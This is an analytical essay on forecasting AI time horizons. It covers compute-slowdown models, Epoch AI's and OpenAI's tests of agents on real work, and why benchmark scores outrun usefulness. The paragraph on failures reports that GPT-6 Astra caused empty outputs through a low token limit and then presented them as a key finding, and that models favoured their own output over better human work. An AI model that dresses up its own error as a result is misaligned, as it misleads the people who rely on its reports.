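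The choice of tasks affects the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If METR's tasks were uniformly four times too easy, the correction would delay every milestone by two doublings, or nine months at the recent pace. An error in the doubling time distorts a long-range forecast far more.

### If compute growth slowed

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to one if the other slowed. In their model the horizon depends only on effective compute. Researchers raise A, the part of it that comes from better algorithms, by running experiments, which also take compute:

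growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing by A^β means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better. A can therefore grow steadily only if researchers keep getting more compute for experiments. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, the result is

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

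where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute grows by 1%. These are logarithmic growth rates, so slowing compute from 4x to 2x a year would cut the growth rate in half. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14. In Nesov's projection, the largest run grows about 1.7x a year after 2029, and the same rule would stretch the doubling time to 18 months.

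The model requires γ to be constant, and the researchers tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, with the same slope for both families. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. That rose to 95% when they adjusted for models trained with more or less data than was optimal for their size. The line covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but levels off a little at the top. The researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

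Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow years.

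The same model gives a rough horizon for a run of 2e29 FLOP. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 3.5x a year. If training compute grew 4x a year, effective compute grew 14x a year while the horizon grew 3.3x, which makes γ about 0.45. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 150 times as much compute as Nesov's guess for Claude Mythos 5. With no change in methods, the horizon would grow by 150^0.45, or about tenfold, from 16 hours to about a month of work. At the pace of the last two years, developers would reach that horizon by early 2028 without such a run.

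The main problem with the model is that many things besides compute grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, including the number of researchers and the money spent on data, and any of them would fit the trend about as well. The model also assumes that compute, not labor, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out a case where AI researchers speed up progress on existing chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they show in an appendix that the result still holds if the number of researchers grows at about the same rate as compute.

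Events since 2025 also fit the model poorly. OpenAI's research spending less than doubled that year, which might mean 2.4 times as many FLOP after accounting for falling computing prices. In the paper's data, OpenAI's compute and horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so the model would predict a horizon doubling time of nine or ten months. The actual doubling time was about half that. Perhaps reinforcement learning gave developers a one-time gain by moving compute to a better use, in which case the old relationship between compute and horizon could return. The 2033 date is worth taking seriously as a warning that slower compute growth could delay progress by years, but the model has already failed to predict one speedup.

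### What happens on real tasks

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could replace its own staff by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from the group's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and planning of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help, and graders judged the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees.

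*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average in the October round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

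Many of the failures came from poor judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

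The score of zero out of 11 tasks understates what the models can do. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do lowers their score. The test was also small and covered only one organization, and a new employee would normally be able to ask questions. Even so, the models' output was helpful but needed changes before it could be used, which is a common experience with AI at work.

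An Epoch AI researcher had tried something similar on a smaller scale early in 2026. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but the interface had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. According to Epoch AI, the researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing this task properly by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. The researcher also gave AI a 50% chance of being able to analyze data and write a publishable article, with two rounds of staff comments, by late 2028 or early 2029.

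The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a broader sample of work, using projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. In the first results, from 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Almost half of the failures were below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or had faulty files, according to Scale AI. The 2.5% figure is out of date. Clark (2026) noted a significant rise on the index in the July issue *Import AI 464*.

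OpenAI has a much larger sample, because its researchers hand their agents real tasks all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimates how often the agents finish them unaided:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
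| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also vary with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and the March figures give about 50 minutes. The October horizon on OpenAI's real tasks was therefore about a seventh of METR's 16 hours, but the horizon on those tasks doubled roughly every five months, almost as fast as METR's. The comparison is rough because each curve rests on only two points, but it suggests that benchmarks exaggerate the length of tasks AI can handle at work more than the rate of improvement.

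OpenAI's success figures are skewed because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. They presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate for all research would be lower. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the increase since March understates the progress. The success charts in the company's September report also left out uncertain outcomes, and the report had no controlled comparison, as The Rundown AI points out. Researchers were running a record number of experiments, but they also had more compute.

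### Why scores and usefulness part

Tasks with clear answers are simpler to train on and to test, because software can easily check each attempt. Models therefore improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure best. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tasks, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. They add that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks.

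The cost of checking also determines whether an unreliable model is useful. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an AI's version takes c hours to check, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If a person has to redo every failure from scratch, then

expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

so AI saves time only if c is less than p × T. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, the limit is about 83 minutes of checking. If checking takes half an hour, AI saves 29% of the person's time. If it takes an hour and a half, the person would have been better off working alone. (A failed attempt often contains something useful, so this is a little harsh on AI.)

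When software does the checking, c is close to zero and even a tiny success rate is enough. A model that proves a theorem in one attempt out of a hundred has a 95% chance of proving it within 300 independent attempts, and a proof checker can discard the failures. This approach is impractical for a research report, because a person would have to read the 300 drafts. That difference largely explains how AI could prove famous theorems in the same month that it failed every one of Epoch AI's office tasks.

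A single score can also hide differences between skills. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A model's weakest skill among those a job requires may determine whether its work is acceptable.

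Some newer tests come closer to office work. In APEX-Agents, professionals in banking, consulting and law write the tasks, and the model works among files and programs it doesn't need. But Epoch AI notes that about 90% of the tasks end in a text answer. Each task also still has a written prompt and a fixed grading scheme, whereas in a real job, working out what the client wants can be a large part of the task.

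Organizations also take time to change how they work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that even at OpenAI, a few people ran many agents at once while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". Some teams there had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled most of those problems. Most companies have less expertise and more old software than OpenAI. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its list of benchmark successes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded that of the whole first half, but revenue doesn't measure how much work customers get from AI.

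Studies of individual workers measure the work more directly, but their results conflict. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* cites a review of seven studies of software engineers, six of which found speed-ups or increases in output of 20% to 70%. The seventh, arguably the most careful, found that AI slowed people down by 20%. All seven studies predate the models of 2026. For science, Epoch AI cautiously forecasts an eventual gain of 10% to 20% within tasks.

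### Measurements that would connect compute to work

The most useful experiment would vary only pretraining compute. A developer could pretrain models with 1e25, 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP on the same mix of data, give them the same later training, and test them on the same real tasks with the same inference budget. The two smaller models would add only 11% to the pretraining compute of the largest. The experiment would need many more tasks than Epoch AI's 11, because chance alone typically moves a success rate near 50% by 15 percentage points with 11 tasks, compared with five points with 100.

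Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of the Llama and Qwen families is the nearest thing so far, but it used benchmarks, and the largest model in it was Llama 3.1 405B. Several other measurements would help:

- Success rates on a fixed set of real tasks that includes those AI has already mastered. Otherwise nobody can tell an improving model from a harder test.
- The time people spend instructing the AI, checking its work and correcting it. Success rates alone don't show whether it saved any effort.
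- Trials that assign tasks at random to people with and without AI. OpenAI could run these on its own research, and they would remove the effect of researchers choosing what to delegate.
- Human results at many budgets of time. Most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline or only one at 8 or 40 hours, as METR (2026) points out, so they can't show where people pull ahead.
- Separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute, published alongside the scores.
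- A list of the tasks that make up a job, to show how much of it a test covers. Epoch AI has made a first attempt for AI research, with more than 60 tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.
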